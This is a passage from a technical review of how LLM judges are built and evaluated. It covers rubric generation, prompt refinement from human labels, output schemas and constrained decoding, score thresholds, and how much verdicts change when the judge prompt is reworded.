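The template from Sharony and colleagues uses the same two examples for every task. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) chose examples to suit the task. They tested this on HealthBench, a set of health conversations from OpenAI with rubrics written by physicians. For each new query, a search model found the 20 most similar queries. The generator, Qwen3-14B, received those queries with their rubrics and wrote a list of criteria for the new query, each worth positive or negative points.

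Dhole and Agichtein used the generated rubrics to score physician-written answers to 300 queries and compared the scores with those from the physicians' rubrics. Spearman's correlation is a rank correlation, like Kendall's tau.

| What the generator received | Spearman's correlation | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| The query alone | 0.426 | −0.035 |
| The query and random examples | 0.466 | 0.397 |
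| The query and similar examples | 0.495 | 0.374 |
| The query and similar examples, without a reasoning step | 0.545 | 0.408 |
| Physicians' rubrics, for comparison | 1.000 | 0.366 |

Similar examples gave the best ranking, but they beat random examples by only 0.029 when the generator reasoned first in both cases. The rest of the improvement came from turning the reasoning off. Training the generator on physicians' rubrics gave a correlation of 0.457, lower than showing it similar ones.

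The average scores show a bigger problem with using the query alone. The same answers averaged 0.366 under the physicians' rubrics but slightly below zero under the generated ones. One of Dhole and Agichtein's examples suggests why. The query came from someone in labour at a rural health post without a surgery unit. The generated rubric had five criteria worth a total of 17 points and five worth a total of −17. All five negative criteria described good behaviour, such as not downplaying the urgency of complications, so an answer lost points for meeting them.

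Under the scoring rule, an answer gains or loses a criterion's points when it meets that criterion. An answer that met all ten criteria would score zero, while one that met only the five positive criteria and did everything the other five were meant to prevent would get full marks. With similar examples, the generator made this mistake of subtracting points for good behavior in only one of its five negative criteria. Even random examples show how negative points work, which may be why they brought the average close to the physicians'. A developer should check for this mistake in any generated rubric with negative points.

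Similar examples also improved the content. By Dhole and Agichtein's similarity measure, the generator missed 41% of the physicians' criteria, down from 56%, and 42% of its own criteria matched none of the physicians', down from 56%. But the criteria also became more repetitive. In the labour example, the new rubric rewarded advice to transfer to a better-equipped facility and separately penalised leaving it out, so the same advice counted twice.

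The method needs a collection of good rubrics from the same field. HealthBench has one, but a developer with a new simulator probably doesn't. The closest substitute would be a few carefully written prompts for other tasks in that simulator. The results for random examples suggest that even loosely related examples can help.

### Human verdicts

The inputs so far describe the task or the work. Human verdicts show what people actually accept, including standards that nobody has written down. The methods that use them are variations on one loop:

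1. The judge model applies the current prompt to cases that people have labelled.
2. A program collects the cases where the judge and the people disagree.
3. A model looks at these cases and proposes new criteria or a revised prompt.
4. The developer keeps the changes that improve agreement on held-out cases, which are labelled cases that played no part in writing them.

*Enhancing LLM-as-a-Judge through Active-Sampling-based Prompt Optimization* (Zhen, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the first three steps with hate speech. The initial prompt asks only for a score between 0 and 1. People give 0.70 and 0.75 to two statements that present stereotypes as observations. A model that is given the judge's errors writes that hate speech can be implicit, and another call adds this to the prompt.

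The fourth step guards against criteria that fit only the cases they were drawn from. A model can nearly always invent a reason why people preferred one answer, and adding that reason to the prompt will often correct the verdict on that case. But the reason may still be wrong, and it may not help with other cases.

Three projects measured the gain from labels in different ways, so the sizes of their gains are not comparable.

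| Method | Labels used | What was measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-Prompt Ensemble | 700 pairs of answers | Agreement with people on 1,000 other pairs | 83.0% | 86.2% |
| AutoMetrics | 57 ratings | Kendall's tau with people's ratings of product descriptions | 0.272 | 0.382 |
| Multi-agent judge designer | At most 30 answers | AUC for correct and incorrect answers | 0.78 | 0.91 |

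#### Criteria from failures

*Auto-Prompt Ensemble for LLM Judge* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) started with 500 labelled pairs of answers. GPT-4o disagreed with people on 92 of them. For each of these, GPT-4o got up to ten attempts to write a criterion that would correct its judgment, which produced 88 candidate criteria. Li and colleagues discarded criteria that barely separated the two answers and kept the 16 that corrected the most failures.

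Each criterion then votes for one of the two answers. The judge's original choice stands unless the votes go against it by at least 11 to 5. Li and colleagues set this threshold using another 200 labelled pairs.

On Reward Bench, a separate benchmark, following the vote improved overall agreement with people only when the threshold was applied. The original judge agreed with people 87.2% of the time. Always following the vote lowered this to 86.8%, while following it only above the threshold raised it to 90.5%. The vote did the most harm where the judge had already been doing well. On one such subset, agreement fell from 96.6% to 77.2% without the threshold and to 92.8% with it.

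This is probably because Li and colleagues ranked the criteria on the same 92 failures that had produced them, so the ranking didn't test whether a criterion would spoil verdicts that were already right. The 200 extra labels partly made up for this. Developers who use this approach should test every new criterion on the judge's successes as well as its failures.

#### Weights from ratings

In *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model proposes about 17 ways of judging a task without starting from individual failures. Most are single criteria or short rubrics, and the system can add existing metrics from a library of 48. It then uses human ratings to decide which to keep and how much each should count.

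The system weights the metrics by partial least squares regression, which suits data with many overlapping measures and few ratings. If X contains the standardised scores from every metric and y the human ratings, the method finds the weight vector w of length 1 that maximises cov(Xw, y)², which gives the weighted sum of scores that varies most closely with the ratings. Because the system uses only one such sum, each metric's weight is proportional to its covariance with the ratings. The system keeps the five metrics with the largest weights, repeats the regression with only those five, and drops any generated metric whose weight is negative.

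With the open model Qwen3-32B as the judge, AutoMetrics correlated better with human ratings than a plain judge did on all five tasks tested, though its correlations were modest, between 0.145 and 0.382. With GPT-4o-mini, it failed on travel plans, which had only 37 training examples. Its tau there was −0.034, compared with 0.199 for the plain judge. On the three larger datasets, performance stopped improving at about 80 ratings.

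Ryan and colleagues also tried the method on an airline customer-service agent from τ-bench. They ran the agent eight times on each of 25 tasks and used the benchmark's programmed check in place of human ratings. The method produced three criteria, about membership benefits, airline policy and when to transfer a customer to a human. An automatic optimiser then used these criteria to improve the agent, whose success rate on 25 other tasks rose from 60% to 72%. Optimising against the programmed check directly gave 68%, and the difference from 72% is within the margin of error.

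This shows that the criteria were useful for improving an agent, but Ryan and colleagues didn't report how often the criteria would give the right verdict on a particular trajectory. Two of the five original criteria had negative weights, meaning that better scores on them went with failure. Ryan and colleagues warn that criteria learned from so few tasks can reflect quirks of the data, and they recommend that an expert review the criteria the system keeps.

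They also found that metrics worked less well with a judge model other than the one used to create them. In Li and colleagues' study, however, criteria written by GPT-4o raised two Qwen models' agreement with people by about three points each. A developer who changes the judge model can start from the old criteria but shouldn't assume the same accuracy.

#### Rewriting the whole prompt

Cao, Driouich and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent LLM Judge*, used the fewest labels. Their judge scores how similar an answer is to a reference answer. In each round, one model tests the prompt on three labelled examples and explains the mistakes, and another rewrites the prompt. The process ends when the prompt does well enough on its examples or after ten rounds.

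The AUC rose from 0.78 to 0.91, compared with 0.83 when Cao and colleagues only added the examples to the original prompt. The judge was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is long out of date, and a current judge would probably gain less. GPT-4, a stronger model, did the rewriting, so some of the gain may come from its knowledge rather than the labels. The reference answers also make this task easier than judging an agent, because the judge doesn't have to work out what success would look like.

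Cao and colleagues don't describe using held-out examples to choose between versions of the prompt. With three examples per round, a prompt could pass by luck, and a later version could be worse than an earlier one. Keeping every version and comparing them on a few dozen separate labeled examples would improve the method with little extra work.

#### Choosing which cases to label

When labels are expensive, it helps to label cases that are likely to reveal a problem. Zhen and colleagues measure the judge's uncertainty about a case as the sum of two variances, one across sampling temperatures (settings that control how random the model's output is) and one across rephrasings of the input. They then choose a batch of cases that has high uncertainty and covers a wide range of topics. People label the batch, a model revises the prompt, and the process repeats.

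This method needs no labels at the start, and it would apply to single trajectories as well as to pairs of answers. Like reversing the order of answers, it misses errors that the judge makes confidently. If the DoorKey judge always mistook an opened door for success, this method would give those clips low priority. A developer should therefore also label some randomly chosen cases.

### Costs and benefits of each input

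| Input | What it can add | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Full task text | Requirements stated in the instruction | Almost nothing if the benchmark has instructions |
| Facts from the environment | The exact end state | Access to the environment and a model to explore it |
| The work being judged | Criteria for details of a particular answer | A generator call per case, and criteria that vary between attempts |
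| Rubrics for similar tasks | The right form, scoring and level of detail | A collection of expert rubrics in the same field |
| Human verdicts | Standards that people apply but haven't written down | Tens to hundreds of labels |

When the judge is used to measure a success rate, the task text and the end state are the best inputs to add first. They define success before anyone has seen an attempt, and a generator can use them separately for each task. There is not yet strong evidence that either helps, but both address the errors easiest to foresee, such as a judge not knowing that the window must be open.

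The evidence for using human verdicts is stronger, but collecting them for every task is rarely practical. At 80 labels per task, the 643 tasks in WebVoyager would require more than 51,000 labels. It makes more sense to label a sample of tasks and use those labels to improve the instructions that all the prompts share, such as how to treat partial success or missing evidence. The developer also has to set some labels aside for testing, because a prompt's agreement with the labels used to improve it will overstate how well it does on new cases.

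## Fixing the form of the answer

The prompt that the generator model writes has to produce answers a program can read, because people can't read thousands of replies by hand. Developers therefore set an output schema, a fixed form for every verdict. It can be as simple as the string "Answer: Yes" or as elaborate as an object with several named fields in JSON, a common text format for structured data.

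### One schema for the prompt, another for the verdict

Generated prompts involve two outputs, each with its own schema. The generator writes a prompt, whose schema in Sharony and colleagues' template is the fixed closing line. The judge returns a verdict, and it can still reply "The agent appears to succeed" when the prompt's closing line is correct.

The answer format requested in the prompt also has to match the one the program expects. If the generator writes "reply PASS or FAIL" and the program looks for Yes or No, the program can't read any of the verdicts. Forcing the judge into the program's format is not a reliable fix. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, report that models produced incoherent output under an enforced format that the prompt didn't mention. It is safer to have a script, rather than the generator, add the same format instruction to the end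 of every prompt.

### Asking, parsing and retrying

The simplest method is to ask for an exact string and search the reply for it. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) asked 25 judge models for short labels such as YES or NO. For most combinations of judge and task, under 1% of the replies were malformed, but the rate was 11% for Qwen3-8B on one task and 22% for a Claude Sonnet model on another. They counted refusals separately, and the Sonnet model refused to answer about a quarter of the time on that task.

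JSON works about as well if the parser tolerates extra text. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tried four answer formats on 37 models. Models with at least 1.5 billion parameters generally included the requested JSON object in their reply, but few returned only the object. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), a simple parser that extracted the first JSON object worked on all 72,620 replies.

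A tolerant parser can also misread a verdict. The parser in *SLMJury* (2026) tries six patterns in order, starting with a verdict in a box and ending with the last use of "correct" or "incorrect" anywhere in the reply. That last pattern has to skip the "correct" inside "incorrect". The parser in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) didn't skip it, so it recorded every INCORRECT verdict as CORRECT. The researchers noticed because the totals didn't match transcripts they had read. A parser that looks for "success" would make the same mistake with "unsuccessful".

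When parsing fails, the program can call the judge again. *GIM* (2026) allows up to three retries per judge call. Retries help with occasional failures but not with persistent ones. In a pilot study for *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), about 24% of the replies from Gemini 2.5 Pro were unreadable because they ran past the limit of 4,096 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), which cut off the verdict at the end. Ayyagari attributes this to the model repeating itself, probably because the study allowed it very little reasoning. Each item went to the judge ten times. Most items kept at least nine readable verdicts and one had none, so the failures were concentrated in a minority of items.

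How a developer handles unreadable verdicts can change the measured success rate considerably. If 24% of verdicts are unreadable and half of the rest are Yes, the success rate is 50% when the developer drops the unreadable ones and 38% when they count as failures. Neither figure is reliable if the judge produces unreadable verdicts more often on a particular kind of trajectory, so the developer should also report the number of unreadable verdicts.

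### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding prevents most of these failures while the model is writing. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. Constrained decoding sets the probability of any token that would break the schema to zero and scales up the others so that they add up to 1. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write this as:

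P_C(s) = P(s) / Z if the schema allows token s, and 0 otherwise

Here P(s) is the model's original probability for the token and Z is the total probability of all the allowed tokens.

Suppose that a judge of DoorKey has to return this object:

```
{"explanation": "The agent opens the door but does not reach the green square.",
 "verdict": "failure"}
```

1. At the start, the schema allows only the opening brace, followed by the field name "explanation".
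2. Inside the explanation, the model can write almost anything until it closes the quotation marks.
3. The schema then allows only a comma and the field name "verdict".
4. For the value of the verdict, it allows only "success" or "failure".
5. After that, the model can only close the object.

The fourth step can hide the judge's uncertainty. Suppose the model gives "partial" a probability of 0.5, "success" 0.3 and "failure" 0.2. The schema blocks "partial", so Z is 0.5, and the other two rise to 0.6 and 0.4. The judge will probably return "success", although "partial" was originally the most probable answer. Adding a third value, such as "unclear", would let the developer see these cases.

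The explanation comes first so that the model can reason before it gives a verdict. Ayyagari used this order, with "A", "B" or "tie" as the verdict, and the parse failures nearly disappeared. In the full study, at least 99.8% of verdicts were valid for every judge and benchmark.

Even this method doesn't make every reply usable. A model that repeats itself inside the explanation can reach the token limit before it closes the object. A reply can also be valid but empty, as some judges' replies were in *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026).

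### Whether strict formats reduce accuracy

Researchers disagree about whether a strict format makes a model's answers worse. Lee and colleagues found clear losses in accuracy when they tested six open-weight models on mathematics, science and logic problems in four formats, with and without constrained decoding. Accuracy was significantly lower than with free text in 72 of the 144 combinations and significantly higher in only 4. Most of the loss came from the request for a format, which lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for constrained decoding.

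Nguyen and colleagues argue that constrained decoding itself does no harm. Let Y* be the correct answer and Z* the product of the Z values at each step of writing it. The probability of the correct answer under constrained decoding is then:

P_C(Y*) = P(Y*) / Z*

If the schema allows the correct answer and the model's reasoning up to that point is the same, constrained decoding cannot make the correct answer less likely, because Z* is never more than 1. Their experiments support this. With the same prompt and reasoning, constrained decoding raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 86.8% to 89.9% on a task of joining the last letters of several names.

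Constrained decoding can do worse than free text read by a tolerant parser. In a hypothetical example from *JSONSchemaBench* (2025), the correct answer is 89000 and a model is about to write "89,000". The schema blocks the comma, and the model writes "890000" instead. A tolerant parser would have read "89,000" as the correct number. The proof still holds, because it rules out such a loss only against a strict parser, which would reject "89,000" for not fitting the schema.

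The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Nguyen and colleagues also found that models often reason worse in JSON than in free text, and they also attribute this to the prompt. Other evidence points to a smaller effect. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a causal analysis that found no effect of output format in 43 of 48 scenarios. Lee and colleagues found little or no loss from JSON in three recent closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5.

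All these experiments had models solve problems rather than judge trajectories, so the loss in performance could be different for a judge. Nguyen and colleagues' largest gains won't carry over, because they came from rules that excluded wrong answers, such as requiring exactly four letters. A yes-or-no schema can't exclude a wrong verdict, because it allows both answers.

With an open-weight judge, the sensible precaution is to let the model reason in free text and apply the schema only to the verdict. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by separating the reasoning from the formatting, either with a second call that reformats the answer or by letting the model think before it replies. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, switching to the schema at the end of a single reply added fewer than 15 tokens.

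### Readable but wrong

A schema can guarantee that a verdict is readable, but not that it is correct. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) compared a schema with a plain request for JSON in agents that take customers' orders.

| Model | Correct with a request only | Correct with a schema |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 83.0% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 31.3% | 30.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.7% | 36.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.0% | 2.0% |

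Only the two-point gain for Gemma was statistically significant, and that model was still wrong 98% of the time.

Judges have the same problem. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026), five judges had to tell customer-service agents that had succeeded from agents that had only claimed to. They returned JSON with a true-or-false "completed" field and a numeric "confidence" field. No combination of judge and prompt reached an AUC above 0.65. The judges for *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) also used a schema, with a written critique before each verdict on a step. Human annotators agreed with the strongest judge about where an error was in about 88% of cases, but agreed with its reasoning in only about 65%.

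### Turning Yes or No into a number

A yes-or-no verdict gives no indication of how close the decision was. Advani got a number by asking the judge for its confidence. Sharony and colleagues instead used the probabilities that the model gives to the two answers:

r = m_Yes / (m_Yes + m_No)

Here m_Yes is the total probability of the tokens that mean Yes, such as versions with different capitalization, and m_No is the same for No. If m_Yes is 0.3 and m_No is 0.2, r is 0.6. The program answers Yes when r is above a threshold, which Sharony and colleagues set at 0.5.

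This is the same calculation as in constrained decoding. If the schema allows only Yes and No, Z is m_Yes + m_No, and r is the probability of Yes once all other tokens are excluded. The method therefore always gives a readable verdict, but it can hide the fact that the judge would otherwise have written something else. If m_Yes is 0.003 and m_No is 0.002, r is still 0.6, even though Z is only 0.005. Recording Z would reveal such cases.

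The method needs access to token probabilities, which not every provider offers. The program also has to read them at the right position. Sharony and colleagues used the first token of the reply, but their prompt asks for "Answer: Yes", which begins with "Answer" rather than the verdict. They don't explain how they handled this. One solution is to start the judge's reply with "Answer:" so that the next token is the verdict.

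### How much the threshold matters

Sharony and colleagues tested a range of thresholds on the 2,000 labelled DoorKey clips. The balanced accuracy in this table comes from them, and the other columns are calculated from it and the published score distribution.

| Threshold | Clips judged successful | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 74% | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.662 |
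| 0.45 | 41% | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.871 |
| 0.50 | 30% | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.938 |
| 0.55 | 19% | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.927 |
| 0.60 | 3% | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.583 |

Small changes to the pass threshold have large effects because about 95% of the scores are between 0.30 and 0.60. At a threshold of 0.40 the judge passes about two-thirds of the failures, and at 0.60 it rejects most of the successes.

The best threshold also depends on the purpose. The threshold with the highest balanced accuracy, 0.50, gives an estimated success rate of 30%, while 0.55 gives 19%, much closer to the true rate of 21%. This is partly luck, because at 0.55 the missed successes and the false successes nearly cancel out, which might not happen with a different share of successes.

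Choosing what an agent should replay is less demanding. Agents trained with a threshold of 0.45 or 0.50 all learned to solve the largest DoorKey grid, and so did agents that used r without a threshold. But averaging r can't replace a threshold when measuring a success rate, because r is not the probability that the agent succeeded. The average over these clips would be about 0.45, more than twice the true rate.

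### A new threshold for each prompt and judge

The right threshold for one judge model can be badly wrong for another. Sharony and colleagues chose each of the thresholds below using half of the clips and tested it on the other half. They used the same prompt for all three models.

| Judge model | Best threshold | Balanced accuracy | Same verdict as Perception-LM-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception-LM-1B | 0.50 | 0.94 | 100% |
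| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.12 | 0.88 | 86% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.89 | 0.85 | 81% |

With these thresholds, a score of 0.3 means success if it comes from Gemma and failure if it comes from either of the other two models, while a score of 0.8 means failure only if it comes from Qwen. The models ranked the clips in roughly the same order but scored them on different scales.

Reading the judge's written answer instead of its score has the same problem, because a model that always writes its most probable token answers Yes roughly when r is above 0.5. That cutoff happens to suit Perception-LM-1B on this prompt, but compared with using their best thresholds, Gemma would probably reject many more clips and Qwen would accept many more.

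Changing the prompt can also shift the scores, sometimes enough to put every clip on the same side of 0.5. A hard threshold is therefore specific to one pair of prompt and judge model, and setting it takes labelled cases. This makes generated prompts more work to use than they seem. Each of the three prompts that Gemini wrote for the DeepMind Control tasks would need its own threshold, and a developer who switched to another judge model would have to set all three again.

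## How much the verdict depends on wording

A generator model could phrase the same judging prompt in many ways, and a developer usually sees only one of them. If the phrasing changes the verdicts, the measured success rate depends partly on wording that nobody chose deliberately.

Sharony and colleagues tested this by rewording their DoorKey prompt in four ways and judging the same 2,000 clips with each version. Two versions were careful paraphrases that kept the rule to answer No when success isn't clear. A terse version dropped that rule, and a vague one asked only whether anything important happened. The threshold stayed at 0.5 throughout.

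| Prompt | What it asks | Clips judged successful | Same verdict as the base prompt | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Whether the clip shows goal satisfaction | 30% | 100% | 0.989 |
| Paraphrase A | Whether the agent completes a goal or subgoal | 21% | 90.9% | 0.989 |
| Paraphrase B | Whether the agent reaches an intended goal state | 25% | 94.5% | 0.987 |
| Terse | "Is a task goal or subgoal visibly achieved in this clip?" | 100% | 30.0% | 0.983 |
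| Vague | "Does anything important happen in this clip?" | 0% | 70.1% | 0.955 |

The success rates can be calculated from the published agreement figures. The terse prompt passed every clip, so any other prompt's agreement with it equals the share of clips that the other prompt passed.

Paraphrase A agreed with the base prompt on 91% of the verdicts, but almost all of the 9.1% that changed went from Yes to No, which lowered the success rate by 9.0 points. Random changes would have partly cancelled out. The true rate was 21%, which matches Paraphrase A's, although Paraphrase A may still have passed some of the wrong clips.

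The direction of these changes would have been hard to predict from the text of the prompts. With paraphrase A, reaching a subgoal counts as success, so picking up the key should be enough, yet fewer clips passed than with the base prompt. The agent picked up the key, opened the door or reached the goal in more than 40% of the clips, but with the vague prompt none of them were marked as showing anything important.

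### Why the ranking survives

If a prompt's wording raises or lowers all the scores together, their order doesn't change, so the AUC stays the same, but every clip can still cross the threshold.

The judge's score r is the probability of Yes relative to No, and its log-odds are ln(r / (1 − r)). If a new wording adds the same amount to the log-odds of every clip, a fairly small shift is enough to put nearly all the scores on one side of 0.5, because the base prompt's scores were so close together.

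| Change in log-odds | A score of 0.30 becomes | A score of 0.60 becomes | Clips judged successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.54 | 0.80 | Nearly all |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 30% |
| −1 | 0.14 | 0.36 | None |

The real shifts were less uniform than this. The rank correlation between the base prompt's scores and the other versions' was between 0.88 and 0.96, so some clips changed rank. Even so, a developer with labelled clips could have made the terse prompt a good judge by choosing a new threshold. Without labels, a developer would be suspicious of a success rate of 0% or 100%, but 30% and 21% both look plausible.

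### Five wordings and five judge models

DoorKey is one simple game, and the judge had only a billion parameters. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test on written text. It covers 33 combinations of a dataset and a judging task, such as deciding whether a chatbot's reply is interesting or whether an answer is correct. Five judge models did each one with five prompt wordings, for a total of 825 conditions.

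One wording was the original and Claude 3 Opus wrote the other four, so the wordings differ in the ways a generator model's prompts would. For example, "Is the response understandable?" became "Is the response in the above conversation clear and easy to comprehend?" People reviewed the new wordings, and annotators compared them in pairs and rated how far they required the same task, with an average score of 76 out of 100. The wordings may still differ somewhat in meaning, since a reply can be understandable without being easy to comprehend.

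Subasic and colleagues measured agreement mainly with Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters. They treated each of the five wordings as a rater.

Rewording the judges' prompts gave kappa values much lower than two baselines. Kappa was 0.89 when the judges received an identical prompt five times, with almost no randomness in their output, and 0.80 when ten people rated items using the reworded instructions.

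| What the judge assessed | Answer | Average kappa | Range across judge models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a reply is interesting | Yes or No | 0.39 | 0.15–0.55 |
| Whether a reply is good | Yes or No | 0.26 | 0.16–0.41 |
| Whether a reply is specific | Yes or No | 0.39 | 0.23–0.55 |
| Whether a reply is understandable | Yes or No | 0.31 | 0.15–0.60 |
| Correctness of an answer | 1–5 | 0.47 | 0.20–0.85 |
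| Whether evidence supports an answer | 1–5 | 0.69 | 0.55–0.90 |
| General quality | 1–10 | 0.28 | 0.20–0.42 |
| Match with a reference text | 1–5 | 0.39 | 0.23–0.54 |

The average of these rows is 0.40, but Subasic and colleagues also give an overall average of 0.24, with 0.21 for yes-or-no tasks and 0.28 for the rest, and don't explain the difference. The lower figures can't be averages of the same results, because the lowest yes-or-no row in the table is 0.26. They probably reflect disagreement between judge models as well as between wordings. The 0.40 figure is more relevant to a developer who has already chosen a judge, and it is still far below both baselines.

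In the two most stable tasks, the judge compares an answer with something definite, such as a reference answer or a piece of evidence. This is a reason to expect a prompt that states the exact end state to produce more stable verdicts than one that asks about "competent" movement, though the study did not include judging agents.

Choosing wordings with very similar meanings didn't guarantee stable verdicts. A model that compares sentences gave most pairs of wordings a similarity between 0.92 and 0.95, yet kappa ranged from 0 to 0.7. The correlation between similarity and agreement was −0.11, which is not statistically significant, though similarity might matter over a wider range. Subasic and colleagues also looked at features such as the judge's assigned role, the length of the prompt and the layout of the criteria, and found none that reliably increased agreement between judge models.

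### When wording changes which model wins

If a new wording affects all agents equally, the choice of wording matters less to a developer who only wants to know which agent is best. To test whether it does, Subasic and colleagues had one judge model evaluate four models under all five wordings, with 100 samples per task, and averaged the results over three sets of samples.

On one set of conversations, the ranking of models stayed the same across wordings of the judging prompt. On questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, models changed position in 43.3% of comparisons between wordings. GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third and Qwen3.6-Plus anywhere from first to last. The average Kendall's tau between rankings was 0.18, where 1 means identical rankings.

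The rankings were least stable on a task with fairly clear right answers, probably because the four models answered these questions about equally well, so a few changed verdicts were enough to reorder them. The same would apply to two agents with success rates of 60% and 63%. Judging both agents with the same wording is still sensible, but it doesn't make a three-point difference trustworthy.

### Separating wording from noise

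A judge can change its verdict even when the prompt stays the same, so disagreement between two wordings is partly noise. For JudgeSense, Bellibatlu and colleagues measured both. Each of their 880 items went to a judge under two wordings, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", and also under an exact repeat. The loss from rewording is then:

loss = agreement on the repeat − agreement between wordings

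Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, gave the same answer about a statement's accuracy 100% of the time when asked again and 95.6% of the time after rewording. These figures are averages across judges.

| Task | Answer | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rating a summary's coherence | 1–5 | 18.1 points |
| Deciding whether a statement is correct | Yes or No | 5.7 points |
| Choosing the better of two responses | A or B | 4.5 points |
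| Choosing the more relevant of two passages | A or B | 3.4 points |

Bellibatlu and colleagues treated two points as the smallest loss that matters in practice. Models from the same developer tend to behave alike, and after the analysis accounted for this, only the losses on coherence and factual correctness were clearly above two points.

Most of the loss on coherence came from the five-point scale. When Bellibatlu and colleagues grouped the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the loss fell to 7.4 points. A yes-or-no verdict should therefore change less often than a rating. It can also hide a change, because a judge can become less confident in a Yes and still answer Yes.

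Subtracting the noise can make an erratic judge look stable. DeepSeek-V4-Flash repeated its coherence rating only 67.0% of the time when the prompt stayed the same and 61.6% of the time when it changed. The drop is only 5.4 points because agreement was already low before the prompt changed. The averages therefore exclude any combination of judge and task with less than 90% agreement when the same prompt was repeated.

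The setup in which a developer runs the judge also affects its consistency. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Haiku through a direct connection and inside an agent harness, which is software that lets a model work as an agent. On coherence, the harness cut agreement on the repeat from 99.8% to 68.4% and agreement between wordings from 79.2% to 56.0%. The measured loss, which is the gap between those two rates, fell from 20.6 to 12.4 points even though the verdicts were much less consistent. A developer should therefore look at the repeat figure first, and measure it in the setup that will produce the real verdicts.

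Larger judges aren't necessarily more stable. Among three sizes of Qwen3, the loss on relevance was 3.2 points for the smallest, 0.4 for the middle one and 3.6 for the largest. Stability also doesn't imply accuracy, since a judge that makes the same mistakes under every wording would have no loss.

Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of JudgeSense partly because one of its wordings asked whether a response contained factual errors. Answering Yes to that wording meant that the response was wrong, so judges that answered both wordings correctly counted as inconsistent. A generator could easily write a similar question, such as whether an agent failed to reach its goal. A script that counts Yes as success would record those verdicts backwards, so it is worth checking what Yes means in every generated prompt.

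### Prompts from different generators

The studies above mostly reword an existing prompt. *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment* (Arabzadeh and Clarke, 2025) comes closer to the situation of a developer choosing a generator. In that study, 15 people and 15 language models worked independently from the same guideline to write prompts for judging whether a passage is relevant to a search query. After unusable prompts were removed, 12 from each group remained.

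With GPT-4o giving yes-or-no verdicts, the model-written prompts had an average kappa of 0.43 with human labels, compared with 0.27 for the human-written prompts. Kappa also varied much less among the model-written prompts, with a standard deviation of about 0.05 compared with 0.31, which suggests that some of the human-written prompts failed badly. With a small Llama model as the judge, the standard deviation for the model-written prompts was about 0.10.

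This result is fairly reassuring about the choice of generator, at least when the instructions are detailed. The guideline defined relevance and gave examples, whereas a generator given only a task name has to supply its own definition of success. The judges were also older models, and no prompt did best with all three.

The verdicts from model-written prompts also agreed more with each other, probably because the prompts used a narrower range of words. That makes the results more repeatable, but it means several generators could share the same mistake.

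### Why the estimates differ

Two other studies give quite different impressions of how much the prompt matters. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) used a judge to classify whether a chatbot ended up agreeing with a claim, disagreeing with it, staying neutral or refusing to engage. When they changed the output format from tags to JSON and asked for the reasoning before the verdict, the judge gave the same verdict as before on 275 of 299 conversations (92.0%).

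In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models choose the better of two answers to each of ten questions. Each model judged every pair 20 times with one prompt and 20 times with another that was meant to be equivalent. The majority choice differed between the two prompts in 5 of the 20 combinations of question and model.

| Study | What changed | Judge models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
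| Sharony and colleagues | Careful paraphrases | 1 | 91–95% of verdicts stayed the same |
| Subasic and colleagues | Model-written paraphrases | 5 | Kappa of 0.40, compared with 0.89 for repeats |
| Bellibatlu and colleagues | Short paraphrases | 25 | Agreement 3 to 18 points lower than for repeats |
| Nogueira and colleagues | Output format and place of the reasoning | 1 | 92% of verdicts stayed the same |
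| Yagubyan | Framing and instructions | 2 | The majority choice changed in 25% of cases |

Part of the difference comes from the measure. If two wordings each produce a Yes for 95% of items and give the same answer on 92% of items, kappa is only 0.16, because chance agreement is 90.5%. This probably helps explain why Subasic and colleagues report low kappas for yes-or-no tasks even though the original wording matched the majority of the five in 94.7% of cases.

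The difficulty of the cases also matters. Yagubyan chose pairs of answers that were close in quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so small changes in a judge's preferences can easily reverse the verdict. An agent that never leaves the starting room should be much easier to judge consistently.

The baselines also differ. In Yagubyan's main experiment, 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority when the prompt stayed the same, so chance may account for some of the five reversals. Nogueira and colleagues didn't repeat the original prompt, so their 8% of changed verdicts could include noise too. When Subasic and colleagues made the model's output more random by raising the temperature to 0.7, kappa for an identical prompt fell to 0.39, about the same as for reworded prompts at almost zero temperature.

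Finally, some rewordings changed the instructions more than others. Nogueira and colleagues kept the definitions of the verdicts, while the terse DoorKey prompt left out the rule about unclear cases. Some of the disagreement in the studies with low agreement may therefore be a reasonable response to different instructions.

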